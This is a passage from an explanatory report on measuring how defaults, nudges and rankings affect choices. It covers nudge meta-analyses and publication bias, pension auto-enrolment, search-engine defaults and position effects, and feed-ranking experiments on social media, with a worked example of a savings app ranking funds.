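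In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data by averaging over many statistical models. Some of the models estimate how likely each kind of result is to be published, and others estimate how much reported effects grow as studies become less precise.

| Type of nudge | Average d before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
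| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Structure, which includes defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 |

The corrected data provided evidence against an average effect for information and assistance but were inconclusive for structure, where the plausible range was 0 to 0.43. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, the overall average rose to 0.11, with weak evidence that it was above zero.

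Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections for publication bias and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They were more concerned about how widely the effects varied. Even if publication bias were severe, they noted, 95 per cent of effects would fall between −0.92 and 1.08, around an average of 0.08, so some nudges might work very well and others backfire. They named defaults as one of the few exceptions to their warning against expecting large and consistent effects. One of them, Daniel Goldstein, had run the organ-donor study.

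Another objection is that an average of such varied studies is meaningless, corrected or not. Joe, Leif and Uri (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, looked up the most extreme results in the data. The largest effect on food choices, d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served some customers 50% larger portions of pasta, and those customers ate more pasta. The researcher who ran that study agreed that it involved no nudge. The largest effect of a reminder, d = 1.18, came from a trial of bedtime text messages to 46 teenagers. The messages had no significant effect on the whole group, but the pooled data included only the significant result for the 20 white participants.

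Joe and colleagues also doubted the correction. For nudges in finance, Maier and colleagues had found an average effect of zero with no variation at all. If that were literally true, neither a default that puts drivers into a type of car insurance nor a note reminding borrowers of a promise to repay would have any effect.

In their reply, Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues accepted that nudges differ and said that with hindsight they would have put "No Overall Evidence" in their title. They defended pooling studies as a protection against chance results. When the bedtime messages are pooled with the other reminder studies, their estimated effect falls from 1.18 to 0.07. Maier and colleagues also calculated that after correction only 21.5 per cent of the effects in the data exceed 0.3.

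In September 2026 Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* reopened the argument by questioning both groups' assumption that the true effects of nudges follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, almost half of all nudges backfire. Because 91 per cent of the reported effects are positive, the models then have to assume that researchers left a great many negative results unpublished. Alternatively, most nudges may do a little good and a few a great deal, which would produce much the same pattern with far fewer missing studies. The data alone cannot show which account is right.

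Replication Index then calculated the average of only the positive effects, which is 0.26 in Maier and colleagues' model and 0.44 in the model that gave Szaszi and colleagues their −0.01. These averages don't show that nudges work overall, because the upper half of any bell curve centred on zero has a positive average. With the spread that Maier and colleagues report (0.32), that average would be about 0.26 even if nudges had no effect overall. A designer would benefit only by knowing beforehand which nudges have positive effects. Another method, which does not assume a bell curve, gave 0.37 for the positive results, with a margin of error from 0.14 to 0.60.

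Both sides accept that effects vary widely, so an assessor will learn more from the most similar nudge that has been tested than from any of these averages. What people wanted beforehand seems to matter. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review from October 2026, reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours, not on whether they are told about the nudge.

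### Trials that nobody could leave in a drawer

Statistical corrections depend on guesses about missing studies, so sets of trials with none missing provide better evidence. For *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained every trial run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that test nudges for government agencies. They compared these 126 randomised trials, which covered 23 million people, with a separate sample of nudge trials from academic journals.

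In trials published in journals, the average nudge raised take-up (the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged) by 8.7 percentage points, from about 26 to 35 per cent. In the nudge units' trials, DellaVigna and Linos found an average rise of 1.4 points, from about 17.5 to 19 per cent. They attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges.

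An effect of 1.4 percentage points is small but real, and can be worthwhile when a message costs almost nothing to send. If the savings app wrote to 10,000 people who had not yet invested, and the message did as well as the average government nudge, about 140 more of them would invest.

### What became of the pension savings

The early pension studies measured participation soon after hiring. Choi and colleagues instead followed contributions for up to five years. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after each firm's change with 55,937 hired in the year before. They converted each person's final balance into the steady share of income that would have produced it, and also counted money that people withdrew when they left the firm.

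A reader of the early studies might project forward from the first year, which gives an average gain of 2.6 per cent of income across the nine firms. The full calculation gives 0.6 per cent. For someone earning $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300.

Part of the gain disappeared because employees without automatic enrolment caught up. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* reproduces figures in which participation among workers hired before automatic enrolment rose from about 25 per cent in their first month to 80 per cent by their twentieth. Employees were also less passive than the theory of defaults suggests. Among those still at the automatic-enrolment firms after five years, about half had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month.

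Some of the firms had also set contributions to rise every year unless employees opted out. Earlier research had found that about 85 per cent of employees accepted such increases. In 21 plans that Choi and colleagues examined, only 43 per cent accepted the first increase, 36 per cent the second and 29 per cent the third. Staff turnover also reduced savings, because many people left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and leavers took 42 per cent of their balances in cash.

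A default can lead some people to save less. The firm with the highest default contribution, 5 per cent of pay, had one of the smallest effects. Its employees had been saving a lot already, and the default seems to have kept some of them below the rate they would otherwise have chosen.

Nine firms are a small sample, and the long-run figure assumes that people who leave behave the same way in later jobs at similar firms. Whatever the exact figure, the default had a large effect on the choice it governed and a much smaller one on the money people ended up with, because they later made other choices that it did not govern.

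### A default with a rival one click away

Google pays about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and phones, even though anyone can switch in a few clicks. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this default in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. They recruited desktop users from an online survey panel and recorded their searches with a browser extension. Of the 1,461 people who kept the extension for the full two months of the study, about 96 per cent used Google at the start.

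Some of the Google users had to choose a default search engine and were given instructions for setting it. Only 1.2 per cent of them chose Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which suggests that the effort of switching was not keeping people on Google.

The researchers offered another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days and did not remind them to change back afterwards. Among those who switched, Bing's share of searches fell from 100 per cent to 66 per cent after a week, 60 per cent after two weeks and 46 per cent after two months. When asked why they had stayed, 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38 per cent said they wanted to keep using Bing.

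To separate inattention from a change of mind, Allcott and colleagues paid a third group to use Bing for two weeks, then made them choose again without payment. A third of those who had switched stayed with Bing. Because they had to choose, they could not have stayed through forgetting, so their experience of Bing must have mattered. Their ratings of its quality had also risen. Using data from all the groups, Allcott and colleagues estimate that about 34 per cent of users are persistently inattentive and that the cost of switching is negligible.

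These results add a fourth cause to the usual three, which is that a default can keep people from trying the alternative and finding out that they might like it. A default can also keep people on a service they like less. Allcott and colleagues' model predicts that making Bing the default on every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points but leave the average user worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year. Setting Bing as the default at first and asking people to choose later would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users almost no worse off.

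The participants had agreed to switch for money, and they were younger and better educated than the average American adult. If a browser company changed the default without asking, people might return to Google at a different rate. The rate may also differ on phones, since the experiment covered only desktop computers.

### A benchmark for rankings

The table sets out the results that an assessor is most likely to need.

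| Fixed arrangement | Effect on the choice itself | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected option, average of 58 studies | About 27 points between two options | No pooled estimate |
| Automatic enrolment in a pension plan | 30 and 72 points more employees contributing, at two firms | Extra saving of 0.6 per cent of income |
| Bing as default, among Google users who accepted $10 | All searches at first | 46 per cent of searches after two months |
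| Compulsory choice of search engine | About 1 point towards Bing | Still small after two months |
| Average nudge in the government trials | 1.4 points | No pooled estimate |
| Information alone | About zero on average, after correction | No pooled estimate |

By this standard, a ranking that raises purchases of Fund B by three percentage points has about twice the effect of the average government nudge and a ninth of the effect of the average default. The starting level also matters, because a three-point rise more than doubles the fund's sales if it starts from 2 per cent but increases them by only 6 per cent if it starts from 50 per cent.

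Published figures are only a rough guide to how a preselected option would affect choices in this app, but the company can measure the effect directly by preselecting Fund B for a random group of users. Any comparison with a ranked list should account for the fact that the list is itself a default when the app opens on it, so some of its effect may come from users not looking elsewhere. The company should also follow both groups for the same length of time, because a default may lose half its first-week effect by the end of the second month. It should record how much money each group still has invested after a year and how much it has paid in fees, since counting only purchases would have made the pension defaults look several times more effective than they were.

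## Measuring what order and selection do in a single visit

A position effect is the change in how often people choose an option caused only by the option's place in the list. Ordinary logs mix this effect with the appeal of the options, because ranking systems place options higher when they predict that people will choose them. Experimenters separate the two by shuffling the list, so that each option is equally likely to appear in any place.

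### The savings app in three orders

A simple model splits the chance of a purchase into two parts:

chance of purchase = chance that the user looks at the position × chance of purchase once seen

Suppose every visitor to the savings app looks at the top fund, 60 per cent look at the middle one and 30 per cent look at the bottom one. The chances of purchase once seen are the software's earlier predictions: 0.030 for Fund A, 0.020 for Fund B and 0.025 for Fund C. For 1,000 such visitors, who invest $1,000 with each purchase, the model gives:

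| Order | Sales of A | Sales of B | Sales of C | All sales | A's share | Yearly fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By purchases (A, C, B) | 30 | 6 | 15 | 51 | 59% | $195 |
| By expected fees (B, C, A) | 9 | 20 | 15 | 44 | 20% | $293 |
| Random | 19 | 12.7 | 15.8 | 47.5 | 40% | $244 |

When the app ranks by purchases, Fund A accounts for 0.030 of the 0.051 purchases per visitor, or 59 per cent. When it ranks by expected fees, Fund A drops to the bottom and accounts for 0.009 (0.030 × 0.3) of the 0.044 purchases per visitor, or 20 per cent. The company sells 14 per cent fewer funds but collects 50 per cent more in fees.

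Raw sales figures can overstate or understate the effect of position. Under the purchase ranking, the top fund outsells the bottom one 30 to 6, a factor of 5, but position accounts for a factor of only 3.3 (1.0 ÷ 0.3). Under the fee ranking, the factor is 2.2 (20 to 9), which understates the effect of position because the most appealing fund is at the bottom. In random order, the three places average 25, 15 and 7.5 sales, which are proportional to their chances of being looked at (1.0, 0.6 and 0.3).

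In the extreme case, the app leaves out Fund A, so its looking chance is zero and nobody buys it, however good it is. Leaving out a fund also helps those ranked below it. Without Fund C, Fund A would move up to second place in the fee ranking, and its sales would double from 9 to 18. Shuffling the displayed funds cannot measure the effects of omission, so the experimenter has to restore the missing fund for a random group of users.

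The model treats purchases as independent, so buying Fund A does not make anyone less likely to buy Fund C, though most savers would probably stop after one. The error is small here because few visitors buy anything. If nobody who bought Fund A went on to buy Fund C, sales of Fund C under the purchase ranking would be 14.6 instead of 15. The error would be much larger in web search, where the top result may get almost half of all clicks. The model also assumes that position affects only whether people look at a fund, not what they think of it once they have looked. This assumption would be wrong if savers took the top place as a recommendation.

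### Hotels in random order

The travel site Expedia ran an experiment that tests this last assumption. In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2016) analysed 166,036 hotel searches made on the site over eight months. Expedia had listed the hotels in random order for about a third of these searches.

Hotels in the top five places of the random lists were 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than hotels below twentieth place, and hotels in sixth to tenth place were 2.7 points more likely. After a click, though, the chance of a booking was about the same at every position. Position therefore affected bookings by changing which hotels people examined, consistent with the model's assumption. Under Expedia's usual ranking, hotels near the top also got more bookings per click, because the site had placed more suitable hotels there. An analyst with only those records would have overestimated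 the effect of position.

People may click less on hotels further down the list because scrolling takes effort or because they expect those hotels to be worse. To separate these causes, Ursu used advertisements for unnamed discount hotels, which Expedia often put in the fifth, eleventh, seventeenth and twenty-third places. An advertisement in fifth place pushed the fifth hotel into sixth place without changing its rank among the hotels, and people clicked on that hotel less. Ursu concludes that effort is the cause, although the advertisement may also have drawn some attention away from the hotel.

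The journal version of *The Power of Rankings* (2018) reports an average position effect of $1.92, down from $2.64 in Ursu's dissertation. Earlier estimates from data without random ordering were as high as $35.

Expedia released only searches with at least one click and deliberately included a high proportion that ended in a booking. The data therefore leave out everyone who saw a randomly ordered list and left without clicking. They can show how clicks vary by position within the random lists, but not how many bookings Expedia lost by shuffling them.

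### Web search and performative power

Outsiders can run such experiments without the company's help. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) wrote a browser extension that rearranged search results on the user's own screen. It hid each results page for about 40 milliseconds while it randomly either left the page unchanged or changed it in one of several ways. Some changes swapped two results, and others removed advertisements or shopping boxes. From September 2023 to January 2024, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people, of which the researchers kept 45,625.

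On Google, the first result got 43 per cent of clicks in its usual place and 24 per cent when the extension moved it down one place. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points, more than half its clicks. In every arrangement, the top result got the most clicks. Quality mattered too, because Google's original first result got more clicks in the top place than the results the extension put there instead.

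Advertisements and shopping boxes also took clicks from the ordinary results. In searches where Google showed a shopping box, a first result with no advertisements or box above it would have lost an estimated 66 per cent of its clicks if Google had added both and moved the result down one place. Only 3.2 per cent of the recorded clicks came from such searches, so this estimate is less certain than those for the simple swaps.

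The researchers designed the experiment to estimate performative power, a measure of how far a platform can change what people do by changing its algorithm. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner introduced it in *Performative Power* (2022). To use it, an investigator specifies a population of N searches, an outcome z and a set of alternative arrangements that the platform could adopt. Performative power is then

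P = max over a of (1/N) Σ E|z₀(q) − zₐ(q)|

where z₀(q) is the outcome of search q under the present arrangement, zₐ(q) is its outcome under alternative a, and E averages over chance. In words, it is the average size of the change in outcome per search, under whichever alternative changes outcomes most.

Suppose the outcome is 1 when the user clicks Google's usual first result and 0 otherwise. The one-place swap then shows that performative power, P, is at least 0.19, and the two-place swap raises this to 0.27. These are lower bounds because other arrangements could have larger effects and because opposite changes can cancel out in an average. For example, if a new order led ten savers to buy Fund A and stopped ten others from buying it, total sales would stay the same, but all 20 changes would count toward performative power.

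As with nudges, an assessor should report both the absolute and the relative change, because a small absolute change can be large compared with the starting level. *Performative Power* cites earlier research in which moving a search advertisement from the second slot to the first added only 0.0048 clicks per showing, but this was 21 per cent more than it got in the second slot. In the savings app, switching from the purchase ranking to the fee ranking lowers Fund A's sales by 0.021 per visitor, or 70 per cent.

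These bounds apply to the whole platform only if changing one person's results does not affect anyone else, a condition that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out in their survey *Performative Prediction* (2023). A test on 85 people would not detect how a shop and users might respond if Google demoted the shop for everyone. The shop might cut prices or buy advertisements, and users might learn to scroll further.

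Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also show how to use an effect on clicks to estimate how much of a business's traffic a search engine controls. Suppose a price-comparison site gets 80 per cent of its visitors from Google, and 70 per cent of those arrive when the site is in the top two results. If Google can divert about 53 per cent of those clicks, it controls 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 per cent, of the site's traffic. The calculation matters in competition cases. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

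The 85 participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted. Only about 600 of the searches were on Bing, too few for a firm estimate for that search engine. The data also predate the general launch, in May 2024, of Google's AI-written summaries above its results, which may have changed how much the first ordinary result benefits from its position.

### Search order and opinions

Search results may also influence what people believe. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published experiments on what they called the search engine manipulation effect. Americans read short introductions to two Australian politicians, chose whom they would vote for, used a mock search engine and then chose again. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages. One group saw the pages favouring one candidate first, another saw the pages favouring the opponent first, and a control group saw the two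 kinds alternate.

The abstract reported that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20 per cent or more, and Epstein has since cited 80 per cent for some groups. The computer scientist Zweig argues in *Watching the watchers* that these numbers greatly exaggerate the effect. The headline measure adds up the votes each candidate gained in the group whose results favoured that candidate, then divides the total by the number of supporters the candidates started with in those groups. In the first experiment, one candidate rose from 8 votes to 22 and the other from 23 to 24. That is 15 extra votes on a base of 31, or 48 per cent, but the two groups contained 68 people, so only 22 per cent of them moved. Zweig also objects that a real search engine would favour one candidate, not both.

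Communications of the ACM reported that the experimenters also recruited 2,150 people during India's 2014 parliamentary elections. These participants knew the three candidates and could vote. Biased search results won over 4, 2 and 4 per cent of the three groups. According to Zweig, the published figure of 20 per cent left out people who had turned against the favoured candidate, and the 80 per cent figure came from a single demographic subgroup of unknown size. An analyst who checks many small subgroups will usually find a striking result in one of them by chance.

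Later experiments have reproduced the effect. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, tested 3,600 people in 39 countries, using the 2015 British election. Support for the candidate favoured by the search results rose by 39.0 per cent, close to the 37.1 per cent in the original online experiment. A warning that the results were biased cut the increase to 22.1 per cent, and labels on each result cut it to 13.8 per cent. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, tested 1,137 Americans without strong views on artificial intelligence, fracking or the origins of sexual orientation, and reported increases of 25.0, 30.9 and 17.8 per cent respectively. Epstein led all these experiments, so they are not independent tests.

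Expressing the results as shares of the people who saw biased lists makes them easier to compare:

| Experiment | Reported increase in support | Net change, as a share of people shown biased results |
|---|---|---|
| Australian candidates, first laboratory test | 48% | 22% |
| Australian candidates, online | 37.1% | About 19% |
| Indian election | 10.6% | 3.6% |
| Artificial intelligence (Epstein and Li) | 25.0% | 12.6% |

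In the online Australian experiment, the favoured candidate gained 25 percentage points in one group and 13 in the other. The control group, which saw the alternating order, moved 6 points towards the first candidate. Compared with the control group, both groups moved 19 points towards the candidate their search order favoured. Search order can therefore strongly influence people who know little about a subject, at least for a few minutes. The participants could not change the query or consult anything else, and they gave their opinions immediately after reading. The Indian result is a better guide to elections in which voters already know the candidates.

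### Labels and explanations

Position mainly affects whether people look at an option, while wording can change what they do after looking. In the model, a label or explanation changes the chance that people buy an option they have seen.

Haya Halimeh and two colleagues tested the effect of wording in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*. Their 529 participants stated what they wanted in an instant coffee or a Vienna hotel, and software recommended four matching products in random order. Two of the four had recyclable or similar packaging, or an environmental certificate. A language model wrote an explanation for each product. One group read only how the products matched their preferences, and the other groups also read about the environmental feature in one of three wordings:

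| Explanation of the greener products | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|
| Match with preferences only | 51% |
| Plain statement, such as "it uses post-consumer recycled packaging" | 54% |
| Benefit stressed, such as less landfill waste | 69% |
| Popularity stressed, as a choice of many similar customers | 67% |

The plain statement made no significant difference, although participants rated those explanations as more useful. Stressing the benefit added 15 percentage points over the plain statement, and stressing popularity added 13. The pattern was similar for coffee and hotels. All three groups that read about the environmental feature also saw a green badge, so the badge can't explain the differences between them.

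The size of the effect depends partly on the set-up. Participants did not pay for their choices, and the researchers removed brands, prices and ratings, which left little reason to prefer one product to another. The same wording would probably matter less if the greener hotel cost $40 more. Researchers should also check whether such messages are true. The team compared the environmental claims with each product's recorded features, and a language model judged 99.2 per cent of the explanations to be supported. That check cannot establish whether many similar customers had really chosen a product, especially one with an invented brand name.

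An assessor can use the model to compare the effects of wording and position. Suppose people who see Fund A buy it with probability 0.030, and a label raises this to 0.040. If the fund is at the bottom of the fee ranking, the label increases its sales from 9 to 12 per 1,000 visitors. Moving the fund up one place without the label would increase them to 18.

### Common errors in measurement

Many tests have too few users. In the savings app, moving Fund A from the top to the bottom cuts its sales from 30 to 9 per 1,000 visitors. A test needs about 700 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For the same chance of detecting the fall in total sales, from 51 to 44 per 1,000, it needs about 14,500 in each group. A company that tested 1,000 people in each group could easily report that its new ranking had "no significant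 effect on sales" when the ranking had reduced them by 14 per cent.

A large number of clicks can make a result look more precise than it is. Repeated clicks by one person are mostly evidence about that person, so 45,625 clicks from 85 people are much weaker evidence about the public than one click from each of 45,625 people.

Another common error is comparing a ranking with the wrong arrangement. The fee ranking reduces Fund A's share of sales by 39 percentage points compared with the purchase ranking, but by 20 compared with random order. If a regulator wants to know what a change in the algorithm did, the right comparison is the previous ranking. Random order is better for estimating looking chances, but it may be so poor that people notice or leave. The European Commission had to stop an experiment on Bing after a week because the altered results were too bad for users.

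Some researchers test a new order offline, using only old records. In *Trading Engagement for Sustainability*, Vestrum, Bergh and Syrdal (2026) re-ranked Amazon products by a mixture of predicted interest and estimated carbon footprint. They then checked whether products that people had later reviewed still appeared near the top. This tests how well the new order fits past behaviour, but it cannot measure how the order influences users, because no shopper saw it. They also note that a review does not prove that someone bought or liked a product, and that people could only review what they had come across. An offline test can still help a company decide which rankings to try.

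The most serious mistake is to count clicks or purchases as benefits to users. Engagement can rise while users gain nothing, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. Satisfaction ratings are not a much better measure of benefit. In the experiment on explanations, they averaged between 5.8 and 5.9 out of 7 in every group, even though the wording changed what many people chose.

The savings app could test its rankings more directly by asking a random sample of recent buyers to choose again. It would show them all three funds side by side in random order, state the fees, let them switch for free and require an answer. Suppose 30 per cent of those who bought Fund B under the fee ranking switched to Fund A, but only 5 per cent of those who bought it under the purchase ranking did. The fee ranking would then have led many people to buy Fund B when they preferred a cheaper fund.

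## Measuring what a ranked feed does over weeks and months

Experiments with shuffled lists show how an option's position affects an immediate choice, but not whether seeing a ranked list every day for two months changes how people think or act. Small effects might add up, or users might learn to ignore the ranking. To find out, researchers randomly assign people to different feeds for weeks and then survey them. The best-known experiments of this kind took place on American social media and measured political attitudes.

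Several of these studies measure affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other political party and its supporters. The usual instrument is a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The wider the gap between someone's ratings of the two parties, the more polarised they are.

### Facebook and Instagram without the ranking

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a reverse-chronological one, which puts the newest posts first. The experiment lasted three months during the 2020 US election, and Meta, which owns both platforms, took part in the research.

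People in the chronological group spent much less time on both platforms. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that on Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 per cent of the feed, and content from the opposing side fell from 20.7 to 18.7 per cent. Content from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences made up the difference. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, views on issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

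Two companion experiments on Facebook found no measurable effect on polarisation. In one, the researchers removed all reshared posts from people's feeds. In the other, they cut exposure to like-minded sources by about a third from late September to late December.

These results are strong evidence that removing the ranking for three months changes political attitudes little. They are weaker evidence that the ranking never had an effect, because participants had already been using the ranked feed, and some spent the time they saved on TikTok and YouTube, which also rank content. Meta's involvement is another concern. Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the project as its rapporteur, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence, according to Iyer.

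### X's ranking, switched on and switched off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching people to a ranked feed and of switching them away from one. In 2023 X users could choose between the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed, so the researchers could assign people to either one without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov. Before the experiment, 76 per cent of them used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24 per cent used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

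This produced four groups, two of which had changed feeds:

| Outcome at the end | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Republican policy priorities (score out of 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
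| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The effect of switching the ranking on is the difference between the first two columns. People whose ranking was switched on scored 4.7 points higher on Republican priorities such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the Trump investigations unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The differences between the last two columns are the effects of switching the ranking off, and none is statistically significant.

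The switch-on estimates are imprecise because they rest on only 1,206 people, those who had been using the chronological feed. For policy priorities, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, and switching on the algorithmic feed moved it 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21). By the formula used earlier for defaults, that is about 5 percentage points, compared with 27 for the average preselected option. But a default usually affects one choice on one form, whereas the feed changed people's opinions about a war and a criminal case.

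Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation. The shift in opinions seems to have come almost entirely from Republicans and Independents, although the sample was too small to confirm this.

### Why switching off did not reverse the effect

Switching off the ranked feed had no effect, even though the sample of 3,759 people who had started on it was large enough to detect a full reversal. The published estimate for the combined index implies a range of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, the estimate would have been about −0.12, far outside that range.

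Gauthier and colleagues found a likely explanation in the accounts people followed. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds, ranked and chronological. Posts from political activists made up 27.3 per cent of the ranked feed and 21.5 per cent of the chronological one, while posts from news organisations made up 11.3 per cent of the ranked feed and 26.7 per cent of the chronological one. Conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts were 1.0 point more common. People who switched to the ranked feed then began to follow some of the conservative activists they saw there.

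Following an account also adds its posts to the chronological feed. By the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed than in those of people who had never switched. Long-standing users of the ranked feed had presumably built up similar lists of accounts over the years. When they moved to the chronological feed, they still followed those accounts and kept seeing their posts.

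The savings app could produce the same pattern. Suppose users can follow a fund to get weekly news about it, and 10 per cent of those who have always seen an alphabetical list follow Fund B. Among long-standing users who have seen funds ranked by expected fees for seven weeks, 16 per cent do. The company then restores the alphabetical list for a random half of these users. They have no reason to unfollow the fund, so 16 per cent of both halves still follow it. A test that switches the ranking off would therefore find no effect, even though a test that switches it on would find an increase of 6 percentage points. Similarly, some people whom Allcott and colleagues paid to use Bing kept using it after the payments stopped.

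The data fit this explanation but do not rule out others. No participant had the ranking switched on and then off again, which would have tested the explanation directly. The people who started on the chronological feed had also chosen it, and they were older, better educated and more interested in news. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits left the results much the same, but it could not correct for traits that the survey did not measure, such as a desire for control.

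The middle columns of the table show that, after seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed answered much like those who had been using it all along. This suggests that most of the effect had appeared by then, but the evidence is weak because the comparison is not randomised.

The results also reflect X's ranking from July to September 2023, when the experiment ran, about three years before X published its current weights. A platform can change its ranking during a study without telling the researchers.

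### Re-ranking feeds with a browser extension

Experiments that switch users between two feeds measure the combined effect of all the differences in ranking. To test one difference alone, researchers can alter the feed with a browser extension, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did with search results. Before the posts appear, the extension sends the list to the researchers' server, where software scores the posts, often with a language model, and returns them in a new order. Researchers can also delete or add posts.

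*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 1,256 users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. Its preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the details. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed.

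The experiment lasted ten days, and the researchers did not change any feeds for the first three. For the next seven, they moved hostile posts far down one group's feeds, which reduced exposure by 91 per cent compared with a control group. They added hostile posts from other participants' feeds to another group's feeds, which raised exposure by 23 per cent. All the feeds, including the control groups', took about three seconds longer to load, so the delay cannot explain any difference.

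People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The margins of error are wide (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first result and 0.17 to 4.79 for the second). In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported feeling about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale. The effect on emotions had disappeared by the final survey. About three quarters of participants said they noticed no change in their experience of X, so few of them probably guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

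Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment ended and did not test whether the effect lasted. They admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political, which excluded about a quarter of those screened, so the effect on the average user of X would probably be smaller. Other researchers can apply the method to other kinds of content, and the team has published a practical guide to it, *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024).

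### Six months on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. They tested five rankings on 9,386 people between September 2024 and February 2025, with the platforms' usual feeds as the control. They chose three of the five through a competition among researchers:

- The first ranking raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
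- Another did the same and also lowered insults, attacks and moral outrage.
- One replaced political posts with others that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced them with posts that a language model expected people in both parties to value.
- The last added stories from 95 credible news sources with a range of political views.

Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point by the formula used for defaults. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The ranking that also lowered hostile posts reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations, and the one that added news reduced it by 0.044. The effects of the other three were in the same direction but not significant.

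The pooled result needs confirmation. Stray and colleagues had registered ten outcomes in advance, and ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one false positive about 40 per cent of the time. The results for all five rankings were in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, although those who dropped out did not differ significantly from the rest.

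The experiment also measured possible drawbacks for the platforms. The new rankings reduced daily use of Facebook by 22 seconds and of Reddit by 12 seconds, but increased use of X by 19 seconds. X's own ranking was therefore not the best possible one for holding people's attention. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly under the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes, which measuring polarisation alone would not have shown.

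A browser extension works only on a computer, but most people use social media on their phones. Participants presumably kept seeing the usual feeds in their phone apps, which would make the measured effects smaller than those of a full change. Stray and colleagues argue that six months was long enough for people to adjust to the new feeds, because industry experience suggests that users adjust to a change in about three months. This assumption is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it.

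### Feeds that researchers built themselves

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky, a social network whose open design lets outsiders build their own feeds. A team led by William Brady studied 2,000 Democrats and Republicans over the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One group got a feed ranked by predicted engagement, in imitation of X and Meta, and another got a chronological feed. A third got a feed that gave less space to toxic posts and to people who post constantly.

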